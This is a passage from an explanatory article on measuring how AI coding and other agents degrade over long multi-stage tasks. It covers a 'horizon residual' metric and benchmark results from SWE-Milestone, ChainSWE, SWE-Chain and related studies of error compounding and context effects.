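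For a manager, the argument matters most at high success rates. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half, compared with 23 minutes for a constant hazard. Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of that of METR's type of curve, though the two fit the data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Nobody has a test set near that size, so a 99% horizon for current agents is close to a guess.

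### Recovery from errors

The formula pⁿ also assumes that one failed stage ruins the project, but an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If the agent repairs a share r of its failures before they do any damage, its effective success rate per stage is p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.9 and ten stages, an agent that repairs no failures completes 35% of projects. An agent that repairs four out of five succeeds at 98% of stages and completes 82% of projects. A test that stops at the first failed check would miss most of this difference.

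People may be good at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If the hazard rate were constant, 12 hours would be eight half-lives, and the success rate would be 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) But METR's graph combines people of different abilities, which flattens the curve just as combining different tasks does. The comparison is consistent with better recovery but doesn't establish it.

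### The horizon residual

All of this infers what happens inside a task from whether the agent passed at the end. Peng and colleagues propose measuring the stages directly and then comparing the prediction with what happens on the whole project. The evaluator divides the project into stages with their own tests of success, and prepares a checkpoint, a saved state from which the agent can start each stage with the earlier ones already complete. The success rates from the checkpoints are q₁, q₂ and so on. On a fixed path where every stage is required, the predicted success rate is their product:

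P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The same agent, with the same prompts, tools and memory, then attempts the whole project from start to finish, which gives P_observed. The horizon residual is

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

The agent with four repairs to make was predicted, from its results on the separate repairs, to complete all four in 41% of runs. It did so in 10%, about a quarter as often, so the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41.

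If the evaluator can also check each stage during the full runs, the residual splits into one term per stage. Let rᵢ be the share of full runs that pass stage i, counting only runs that passed all the earlier stages. Then

Γ = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ)

Peng and colleagues suggest terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs.

| Repair | Success from checkpoint | Success in full runs that get this far | Term | Runs still successful |
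| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 | 65 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 32 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 | 14 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 | 10 |

The third repair has the largest shortfall, so a researcher would start there. Later terms take more runs to estimate because fewer runs reach those stages, with only 14 of the 100 reaching the fourth repair (last column).

A positive residual means that the agent does worse on the whole project than predicted, and a value near zero means that the prediction and the result agree as far as the data can show. A negative value means that the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it recovers from errors or uses feedback that the separate tests leave out. A residual of zero doesn't mean that the agent is good at the project, since an agent with predicted and observed success rates of 5% also has a residual of zero but fails 95% of the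 time.

*Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a wrench-and-screw assembly task with three stages: grasp, insert and rotate. When each stage started from a state that an expert program had produced, one version of the robot's control system succeeded 98.4%, 92.2% and 99.2% of the time. The product of these rates is 90%, but the system completed the whole task in only 54.5% of attempts, a residual of 0.50. Nearly all of the shortfall appeared when the robot had to insert after its own grasp. It completed those two stages together 55.5% of the time, while the product of their separate success rates is 91%. Many grasps probably passed their own test but left the parts badly placed for insertion.

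The researchers then added a training reward based on a "foresight predictor". The product of the success rates on separate stages fell slightly, to 87%, but success on the whole task rose to 85.6%, and the residual almost vanished. Choosing between the two systems by their scores on separate stages would have meant picking the one that did worse on the whole task.

### Three kinds of baseline

The prediction depends on what the agent receives at each checkpoint, and Peng and colleagues distinguish three baselines.

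The product baseline, used above, requires checkpoints that form a single path, so that the end of each stage could be the start of the next.

An oracle-scaffolded baseline also multiplies success rates, but takes each checkpoint from a clean reference solution. This baseline is often easier to build, but an agent may solve a stage correctly in a different way from the reference solution. For example, the agent may store dates as text while the reference solution stores them as numbers, and both can pass the first stage's tests. The agent's results from a later checkpoint with dates as numbers are then weak evidence of how it would do if it continued from its own code. The baseline must therefore also assume that such differences don't affect success on later stages.

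A checkpoint simulator suits projects where the agent can retry, recover or choose between several routes. The evaluator estimates how often the agent moves from one state to another, including from a broken state back to a working one, and uses those rates to simulate many complete projects. This handles recovery much better than multiplying the success rates of the stages, but it requires far more data.

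In all three cases, evaluators have to predict success for each project separately and then average the predictions. Suppose an agent passes every stage of half its projects and 60% of the stages in the other half. Its average stage score is 80%, which would give a prediction of 41% success on four-stage projects. The correct prediction is the average of 100% and 13%, or about 56%. Using the overall average would make the agent seem better at long projects than its stage scores can explain.

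### Why the residual doesn't identify a cause

An agent that starts from a checkpoint usually gets correct files in place of its own, an empty context window instead of a long record of past work, and a clear statement of what to do next. It may also get a fresh budget for each stage, which gives it more total time and retries than a full run. Any of these differences could produce a positive residual.

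The stage-by-stage terms show where a problem appears, which may not be where it began. For example, a poor choice in the first repair could pass that repair's test and cause no trouble until the third.

The evaluator can test one suspected cause, such as the long record of past work, by having the agent repeat the project with its context cleared at intervals and its files, instructions and budget unchanged. Peng and colleagues would recalculate both the expected and the observed success rate under each condition. Even then, the experiment measures only the total effect of clearing the context, and clearing it could help for several reasons.

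### The protocol and its weak points

Peng and colleagues set out eight steps for coding agents and other agents that work through a command line:

1. Before testing, write down the stages, how they depend on each other, the tests of success, the tools and the rules for recovery.
2. Define the checkpoints, including the files, the visible history, the information given to the agent and the treatment of valid alternative solutions.
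3. Report the budgets for separate stages and full runs. Where possible, compare them with equal budgets per stage and again with equal total budgets.
4. Test the stages and report the number of attempts, the uncertainty and the variation between tasks. Decide in advance how to treat success rates at or near zero.
5. Choose the baseline that suits the project.
6. Calculate the prediction before running the whole project, then test targeted changes such as clearing the history or repairing the files.
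7. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable stages and checkpoints. Call a finding robust only if the residual keeps the same sign, and otherwise report the range.
8. Audit the benchmark itself for selective inclusion of tasks, leaked answers and training on the test material.

Step 7 addresses the most awkward problem, that no project has a single correct division into stages. Dividing a project more finely gives the agent more clean starts, which can raise the prediction and therefore the residual. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable sets of checkpoints might give residuals with opposite signs. They would then draw no conclusion about that project, which is honest but could leave an evaluator without a result after a lot of work.

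Checkpoints can also give away part of the answer. An instruction to update the storage code reveals where the fault is, and a saved state may contain pieces of the reference solution. In a full run, the agent has to work this out itself. Peng and colleagues recommend testing agents both with the stages spelled out and with only the final goal, which would show how much the hints help.

Low success rates make the estimate unstable. Suppose the evaluator in the four-repair example tests each repair and the whole project 50 times each. By Peng and colleagues' approximate formula, the 95% interval for the residual goes from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent could be doing 1.7 to 10 times worse than predicted. The full runs account for about 90% of the variance, so more tests of the separate repairs would barely narrow the interval. If no full run succeeds, the residual is infinite, and the evaluator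 has to use partial progress instead.

A more basic objection is that the residual may add little to a plain comparison between separate and continuous tests. Peng and colleagues list this among the findings that would substantially weaken their case. The robot results suggest that the residual does add something. The system averaged about 97% success on the three stages tested separately but only 54.5% on the whole task, a drop of about 42 percentage points. Multiplying the stage success rates shows that compounding explains only about 7 of those points, which leaves 35 for some other cause. With 20 stages, compounding alone could have explained nearly all of the drop.

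### Whether anyone has done it

Peng and colleagues compared nine representative studies with their protocol and found that none carried out all of its steps. Three, including SWE-Milestone and ChainSWE (a benchmark of successive bug fixes), tested matched stages separately. Only one came close to combining the results into a prediction, and it used an artificial task. None checked whether its conclusions would hold with different stages or checkpoints.

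No study since appears to have completed the sequence. The robot experiment included separate stages, full runs and a targeted change, but the researchers did not combine the stage results into a prediction or try other ways of dividing the task. Zhao registered the experiments in advance, compared the same steps in arithmetic chains of two lengths, and varied the prompt to separate possible causes, but did not multiply stage results to predict success on the whole chain. For software projects, the best evidence still comes from studies that run the same work separately and in sequence and report both scores.

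## The same work tested separately and in sequence

SWE-Milestone offers the most detailed comparison of this kind. Its scores drop from above 80% to 38% at best, but how much of that drop is due to the agents depends on how Deng and colleagues made and scored the milestones.

### Turning a project's history into milestones

The raw material is commit history. A commit is a saved change to the code. Many commits only correct a typo, while a few rewrite a whole component, and their order shows when people finished the changes, which may have little to do with which change needed which. Deng and colleagues took the commits between two releases of each of seven open-source projects, including the machine learning library scikit-learn and the search tool ripgrep. Their pipeline, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, worked roughly like this:

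1. Drop commits that change only documentation, tests or configuration.
2. Link the remaining commits. One depends on another if it edits lines that the other wrote. The pipeline also records which functions each commit changes and which files tend to change together.
3. Have an AI agent pick "seed" commits that each begin a distinct piece of development. Other agents gather related commits around the seeds until every commit belongs to exactly one milestone.
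4. Add dependencies that the edited lines don't reveal, such as one milestone calling a function that another introduces. Split very large milestones and merge very small ones.
5. Rebuild the project by applying the commits in dependency order, and check that the code compiles and the tests run. If a commit won't apply, a dependency is usually missing from the graph, and the agent adds it.

The finished graphs have 98 graded milestones and 109 dependencies. On average, the maintainers' own version of a milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files. For six of the seven projects, Deng and colleagues estimate that a typical milestone would take a person one to three days.

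Another AI agent wrote a specification for each milestone by working backwards from the maintainers' code, and human reviewers corrected it. As one check, the reviewers had a strong coding agent attempt each milestone separately, looked at the tests it failed, and added to the specification any information the agent could not have inferred. After several rounds, leading models typically scored 80% to 90%.

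This is a sensible way to make sure the milestones are solvable, but it means the high scores on milestones tested separately partly result from the design. The reviewers also replayed whole sequences and filled the gaps they found, which should reduce the bias but not remove it.

### One codebase, graded elsewhere

In the separate condition, the agent starts each milestone from the maintainers' code. In the sequential condition, it starts from the older release and reads its tasks from a queue. A milestone joins the queue once the agent has submitted every milestone it depends on. When the agent finishes a milestone, it tags the code. The evaluator copies the tagged code into another container and runs the tests there, while the agent keeps working in the original codebase. The agent can't resubmit a milestone, but it can repair the code while working on later ones.

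For each milestone, let R be the number of tests for the new behavior, F the number of those that the agent gets to pass, and B the number of existing tests that it breaks. Then

Recall = F / R

Precision = (F + 1) / (F + B + 1)

Score = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when an agent changes nothing. The score is a harmonic mean, so it stays low unless both recall and precision are high. Deng and colleagues average the scores within each project and then across the seven projects.

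An average milestone has 17 tests for new behavior and 6,218 existing tests, which makes the score very sensitive to regressions. Suppose an agent passes 12 of the 17 new tests, for a recall of 71%. If it breaks 5 existing tests, its precision is 72% and its score is 71%. If it breaks 100, which a single bad line in a shared file can do, its precision is 12% and its score is 20%, even though 98% of the existing tests still pass.

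The list of existing tests also seems to come from the maintainers' code at each milestone. If so, a test that the agent breaks in the third milestone and never repairs counts against every later milestone. The score in sequence can then keep falling even if the agent makes no new mistakes.

### What happened in sequence

| Model and scaffold | Score | Precision | Recall | Milestones fully resolved |
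| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 29.6% | 29.6% | 47.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 25.9% | 28.0% | 40.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
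| GPT 5.2, Codex CLI | 23.3% | 20.9% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.2-Codex, Codex CLI | 13.5% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 4.8% |

The last column shows the percentage of milestones where every new and existing test passes. Gemini 3 Pro did best at 13.37%. The milestones that agents fully resolved were mostly early ones with few prerequisites.

The largest drop was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% with milestones tested separately and 21.1% in sequence. On element-web, a chat application, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on separate milestones than any model did in sequence, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

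Deng and colleagues also tracked recall and precision as the projects went on. Cumulative recall rose in nearly a straight line, so agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate. Cumulative precision flattened early for every model. The researchers conclude that agents don't lose the ability to write new code but can't stop regressions from piling up. That fits the data, though counting old regressions repeatedly would also make precision flatten.

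With the same scaffold and reasoning setting, GPT 5.2 scored almost ten points higher than GPT 5.2-Codex, a version specialized for coding. Deng and colleagues suggest that tuning a model for isolated coding tasks doesn't necessarily help with long projects. They also observed that GPT 5.2-Codex rarely ran tests to check its work, which is a more specific explanation. The later GPT 5.3-Codex beat both models, so specializing in code can't be a handicap in itself.

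### How errors spread

Deng and colleagues looked for every test that went from passing to failing in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. They traced each of these tests through the later milestones until the agent repaired the fault or the run ended. As the projects went on, a growing share of the failures came from faults left over from the agent's earlier work, and a growing share of tests could not run at all.

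Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the agent's code with the maintainers' and classified the original mistakes. About 57% of the events in these chains went back to logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing but got it wrong. The rest came from leaving out a required part or making unnecessary changes. Logic errors that kept later tests from running made up 17% of all events. (These labels come from one model's reading of another model's code, so the percentages are approximate.)

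A case from Dubbo, a framework for connecting services, shows how reasonable such a mistake can look. The agent had to stop a component from decoding a certain kind of parameter. The maintainers put the check in the function that fills in the parameter's value, so the component still accepted the parameter and another part of the framework supplied the value. The agent put the same check in the function that decides whether to accept the parameter, so the component rejected it and three existing tests failed.

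### Does compounding explain the drop?

A fall in the average milestone score from above 80% to 38% means that earlier work affected the scores of later milestones. Error compounding alone can't lower this average, because each milestone is scored separately and failing one doesn't set the others to zero. An agent that scored 80% on every milestone regardless of what came before would average 80% in a sequence of any length.

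The agent's score can drop over a sequence even if it doesn't get worse at programming, because some later tests can't pass if an earlier feature is missing. Deng and colleagues call a dependency strong when leaving out the earlier milestone makes the later one fail to build or fail its tests. If an agent working through a chain of strong dependencies completes 80% of the milestones whose predecessor works, and none of the others, its failures compound. It completes the first milestone 80% of the time, the second 64% and the third 51%. Its average completion rate is 59% over four milestones and 36% over ten.

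The real graphs are less severe than this example, since many milestones have no strong dependency and agents get partial credit. The main chain in scikit-learn is five milestones joined only by strong dependencies, which may help explain why scikit-learn had the largest drop. But an agent with a 93% success rate at each stage would still average about 81% over such a chain, far above 21.1%. Something else must have contributed. Inherited regressions are an obvious candidate, and so is the maintainers' code in the separate condition, which gives agents correct examples of how the project does things.

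### Fixing one bug after another

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, ran a simpler experiment that makes some of these explanations easier to separate. They took 304 bugs in 54 Python projects from six existing SWE-bench-style datasets and arranged them into 100 chains. Bugs in a chain affect overlapping files, functions or classes. Ninety-seven of the chains have exactly three bugs.

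Agents worked on the bugs in three ways:

- from the correct state, with the maintainers' fixes for all earlier bugs already in place
- from the agent's own code, with a new conversation for each bug
- from the agent's own code, with the conversation carried over as well

Across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from the correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. All 21 combinations did worse from their own code. Agents that kept the conversation fixed 36.9%, almost the same share. Since starting a new conversation didn't prevent the drop, the state of the code must account for most of it.

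The results for each position in the chain are more informative than the averages.

| Model | Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Correct | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Its own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Correct | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
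| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Its own | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

The first bug has the same starting code whether bugs are tested separately or in sequence, and the scores differ by about a point at most, which is a useful check on the experiment. Later bugs are easier than the first when the agent starts from correct code, so the decline can't come from later bugs being harder.

### A failed fix costs more than a passing one

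However, the separate tests in the same data predicted success on whole chains fairly well. An agent fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when it started each fix from the correct state, and in 17.0% when it worked from its own code. The product baseline uses the first figure to predict success on the whole chain, so the horizon residual is about ln(20.0 / 17.0), or 0.16, compared with 0.50 for the robot assembly task.

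The two results are consistent if nearly all of the drop in performance comes after a failed fix. GPT-5.5 fixed 28.2% of the third bugs when working from its own code, and it completed whole chains about 23% of the time. Most of its successes on third bugs were therefore in chains where it had fixed every bug. When it had already failed to fix at least one bug, it fixed the third only about 10% of the time, compared with 76% when it started from correct code. Code that passed its tests was usually good enough to build on, at least for another bug or two.

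Some of this probably comes from how the bugs are scored. When the agent reaches the third bug, the existing tests that must keep passing can include the test for the first bug. If the agent never fixed the first bug, that test fails and the third bug counts as unresolved, even if the agent fixed it correctly.

Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs in the configuration that keeps the full conversation without summaries. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from the correct state. They attribute all 318 to the accumulated code, which is too strong a claim because a model can pass one run and fail another by chance. The 663 also apparently leave out some failures, since the success rates imply about 900 across the seven models. The scores by position are better evidence of the accumulated code's effect.

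In 40% of the 318 cases, a test that should have kept passing failed. In 34%, the agent produced no usable patch or the tests would not load. In the remaining quarter, the agent did not fix the bug.

Earlier fixes caused later failures mainly by leaving out necessary edits. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to one shared file, missing edits outnumbered unnecessary ones by about nine to one. In a chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the maintainers' fix changed five files. The agent changed only the two that the issue named, and a later test failed because it needed the other changes. In a chain from amaranth, a hardware design tool, the agent rewrote three unrelated files along with the four that needed changing, and all eight tests for a later bug failed.

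The MONAI agent may not have made a mistake. A maintainer reading an issue may know that the surrounding code needs reorganizing, but an agent can't be expected to guess what a later test will require. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think it affects a small portion of the failures. The portion could be larger, since missing edits account for so many of the failures.

They also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of the bugs from the correct state. This filter excludes chains that are too hard to be informative, but it also selects for bugs that are easy to fix from correct code. Chains chosen without this filter would probably show a smaller gap.

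### Do separate scores still pick the better agent?

Even if separate scores are too high, they could still be useful for choosing between agents. Jin and colleagues list each model's SWE-Bench Pro score, which allows a comparison. The last two columns below are for the configuration with the full conversation history.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | ChainSWE bugs, correct code | ChainSWE bugs, own code |
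| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 69.1% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.4% | 64.8% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.1% | 64.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.4% | 61.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 64.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 61.8% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.4% | 42.8% | 29.6% |

The models rank in nearly the same order whether they are tested on the same bugs separately or in sequence, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be an identical order and 0 no relation). The correlation between SWE-Bench Pro scores and scores in sequence is only 0.13. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first on SWE-Bench Pro but fifth in sequence, while GPT-5.4-nano goes from last to second.

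Seven models are too few to put much weight on either number, and those two models account for most of the disagreement. Still, SWE-Bench Pro ranks the models differently even when they start from correct code, so much of the mismatch comes from different tasks and scaffolds. A company comparing agents for its own project would do better to test them on separate pieces of that project than to rely on a general benchmark.

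### Upgrading a package release by release

*SWE-Chain* (2026) covers longer sequences. Agents take a Python package through 10 to 17 consecutive upgrades, starting each one from the code they produced in the last. One chain takes the web framework Flask from version 2.0.0 to 2.3.3. The benchmark has 12 chains, with 155 upgrades and 1,660 requirements in total. GPT-5.4 wrote the requirements from the release notes and the real code changes. Each upgrade begins in a new session, and if the upgraded code fails to load or run properly, the agent gets one chance to repair it.

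Across nine combinations of model and scaffold, agents passed 44.8% of the tests for new behavior on average. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 60.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 57.5%. Chain averages ranged from 23.3% to 68.5%, and chains with larger codebases and bigger upgrades were generally harder. Agents did not also attempt the same upgrades starting from the maintainers' code, so the results don't measure how much working in sequence lowered their scores. They do help with interpreting SWE-Milestone in two ways.

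Much of the damage was easy to repair. The single repair attempt raised average precision from 54.0% to 65.4%, mostly by removing faults such as failed imports, which can make many tests fail at once. *SWE-Chain* counts a regression only at the upgrade where the test goes from passing to failing on the agent's own code. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 51% on SWE-Chain before any repairs, compared with 38% on SWE-Milestone. The projects differ, but the counting rules would produce a gap in that direction.

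Second, precision can depend heavily on how the requirements are written. On one chain, from the testing tool pytest, Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 7.8% when the researchers gave agents only a statement of each problem. When they added what the change should achieve and what it must leave alone, its precision rose to 88.1%, while its success on the new behavior rose only from 62.6% to 66.1%. GPT-5.5's precision rose from 9.5% to 92.1%. An agent that seems unable to protect existing code may only lack instructions about which parts must stay the same.

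Scores in sequence are rising quickly. In evaluations from April and May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8% of the new tests and Opus 4.6 passed 44.3%, although the newer model ran at a higher reasoning setting. But the drop in score from working in sequence may not be shrinking. On ChainSWE, Opus 4.7 scored 39% lower when it worked from its own code than when it did the tasks separately, and Opus 4.5 scored 37% lower. None of the three software benchmarks has comparable published figures for the leading models of late 2026, which could be considerably better.

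### Keeping the session but resetting the code

Froger and colleagues tested nearly the reverse of ChainSWE's second condition. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents worked through up to 40 tasks in one session, keeping their conversation and home directory, but the evaluator restored the maintainers' code before each task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored within 0.8 points of its result when the tasks were run separately, and GPT-5.4 within 0.2. However, GPT-5.4 became less consistent, as the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

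Opus 4.6's performance barely drops over a long session when someone else keeps the code in order, but its score on SWE-Milestone is less than half as high when it has to build on its own code. The tasks differ, but together with the ChainSWE results, this is fairly strong evidence that inherited code hurts performance more than a long history does, at least for the better models.

Models that score about the same on separate tasks can differ in how well they handle a long session. On one set of tasks for a phone assistant, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70.1% when every task started fresh. In continuous sessions, DeepSeek lost between 5.3 and 6.3 points on every set of tasks, while GPT-5.4 stayed within 0.3 points of its separate scores on average. Application data and files carried over between tasks along with the conversation, so the conversation may not be the only cause.

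### Everyday projects

The most recent comparison, *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), covers work beyond software development. Its 32 projects were collected from people with varied backgrounds and rebuilt in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later subtasks depend on decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones, and a project can take thousands of steps. Programs check the final state of the applications, and graders assess the documents against an average of 195 written criteria per project.

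The strongest model in the December 2026 study fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a more developed one. No agent completed a whole project, which is close to what we would expect from the subtask scores. At 38.5% per subtask, an agent would finish a project of five independent subtasks less than 1% of the time, so it would probably complete none of 32 such projects.

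Agents also attempted some of the subtasks in isolation, under identical scoring criteria. Chua reports that they did substantially worse on these subtasks inside the projects. As with SWE-Milestone, multiplying success rates across subtasks can't by itself explain the drop, because each subtask was scored individually. A wrong value from an earlier subtask could explain it, as could the thousands of steps the agent had already taken.

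## Why later stages go worse

An agent that does badly late in a project may have reached harder tasks. It may also be building on broken files, repeating its earlier mistakes, handling too much text, pursuing the wrong goal or failing to check its work. Several of these often happen in the same run, so a falling score doesn't show which one caused it.

### Labeling failed runs

One approach is to read the failed runs and classify what went wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, did this with a benchmark named HORIZON. They made tasks longer by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a robot simulator. A language model then read the failed runs and assigned labels from a list of seven:

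- environment: the agent misses an error or a change in its surroundings
- instruction: the request is unclear, or the agent misunderstands it
- false assumption: the agent takes something for granted without checking
- planning error: the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order
- history error accumulation: an early mistake carries forward
- catastrophic forgetting: the agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context window
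- memory limitation: the information has dropped out of the context window

The researchers conclude that planning errors and forgetting become dominant as tasks get longer. On a sample of 40 runs, the model's labels agreed closely with one person's, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed less closely with each other, scoring 0.61.

Peng and colleagues point out that this kind of agreement shows that others can reproduce the labels, not that the labels identify causes. An agent that forgets a constraint, plans badly as a result and carries the mistake forward could get three labels, which wouldn't show which problem has to be fixed for the run to succeed. The labels also cover only failed runs. If agents forget constraints just as often in successful runs, forgetting may not explain much. To establish a cause, researchers have to change one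 thing and run the agent again.

### Is the later work harder?

Researchers can rule this out by giving agents the same work separately and in sequence, as ChainSWE did.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* used artificial tasks in which every step is the same kind of operation, such as updating an account balance. Accuracy per step still fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Some of this drop may come from earlier errors carrying over, since a wrong balance stays wrong. The models tested were also older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini. When a benchmark tests agents on its stages only in sequence, harder late work remains a possible explanation for worse results in later stages.

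### A damaged working state

ChainSWE gives the best evidence that broken code lowers later scores. Code can also pass its tests and still become harder to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with 36 programming problems that have 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python code. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later.

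The agent never sees the tests. It keeps its code from stage to stage but starts each stage with a new conversation, so a long conversation from earlier stages can't be making it do worse.

None of the 15 models completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. Tests from earlier stages still count, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Without those older tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages.

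Orlanski and colleagues measured the quality of the code in two ways. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function f gets a weight

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is roughly the number of separate paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the combined mass of functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

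Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues examined 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents | Open-source projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

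The benchmark doesn't show that this decay causes the failures. The share of stages where agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of problems to 35.5% at the end, but later stages may be harder regardless of code quality. A test of different prompts also counts against decay as the cause. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code might improve results in projects longer than eight stages, but nobody has tested that on this benchmark.

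### Mistakes in the history

An agent's record of its own past work can mislead it even if its files are fine. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word in a set. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −15, the answer is 25.

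Almost every model got the first turn right nearly every time. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in the first experiment, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. They then tested the model at turn 100, keeping the number and format of the turns the same. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the model wasn't penalized for carrying an old error forward. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. They call this effect self-conditioning.

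The effect held for Qwen3 and Gemma3 models answering without reasoning first, and for much larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so increasing model size largely solved the problem of length. Neither larger size nor prompting models to work step by step solved self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, however, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The training may reward getting the task right over continuing a pattern, and the software removes old reasoning from the history, so the model works out each turn afresh.

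Later work suggests that reasoning before acting, as most leading agents now do, reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% after seeing one wrong solution. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same set and from 87.5% to 81.7% on another. Telling models that the earlier solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new attempts still resembled the wrong one in structure.

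The two results are compatible because a model doing the running-total task can ignore everything except the dictionary, the last total and the new word. A wrong solution to the problem the model is working on is harder to ignore, and an agent returning to its own failed patch faces much the same difficulty.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An et al., 2026) measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulation in which agents do household tasks through text commands. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. This gap may overstate the effect, because difficult tasks produce both more errors and more failed runs.

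The researchers therefore paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions that left the simulated house unchanged. The agent continued with the same number of actions left. In other copies of the runs, they inserted the same amount of neutral text. The failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. Failing runs can contain far more than three errors, so the full effect may be larger. Still, most of the 33-point gap probably comes from task difficulty.

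The wording of error messages can make the problem worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models often repeat a command that has just failed. They are about twice as likely to do so when the error message quotes the failed command, which many programs' messages do by default.

### The length of the text

In the ALFWorld experiment, even neutral text lowered success, by nearly six points after three turns. It is unclear whether length itself caused the drop.

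*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tried to measure the effect of context length by masking filler text, which keeps the text in place but stops the model from attending to it. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens (words or pieces of words). But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) shows that masking is a poor test of length, because it leaves gaps of a kind that never occur in training. With about 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, models found the right information 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was unmasked, and only 48% to 54% of the time when it was masked. Unmasked filler can also hurt performance, as long stretches of blank space sharply lowered one small model's score on exam questions.

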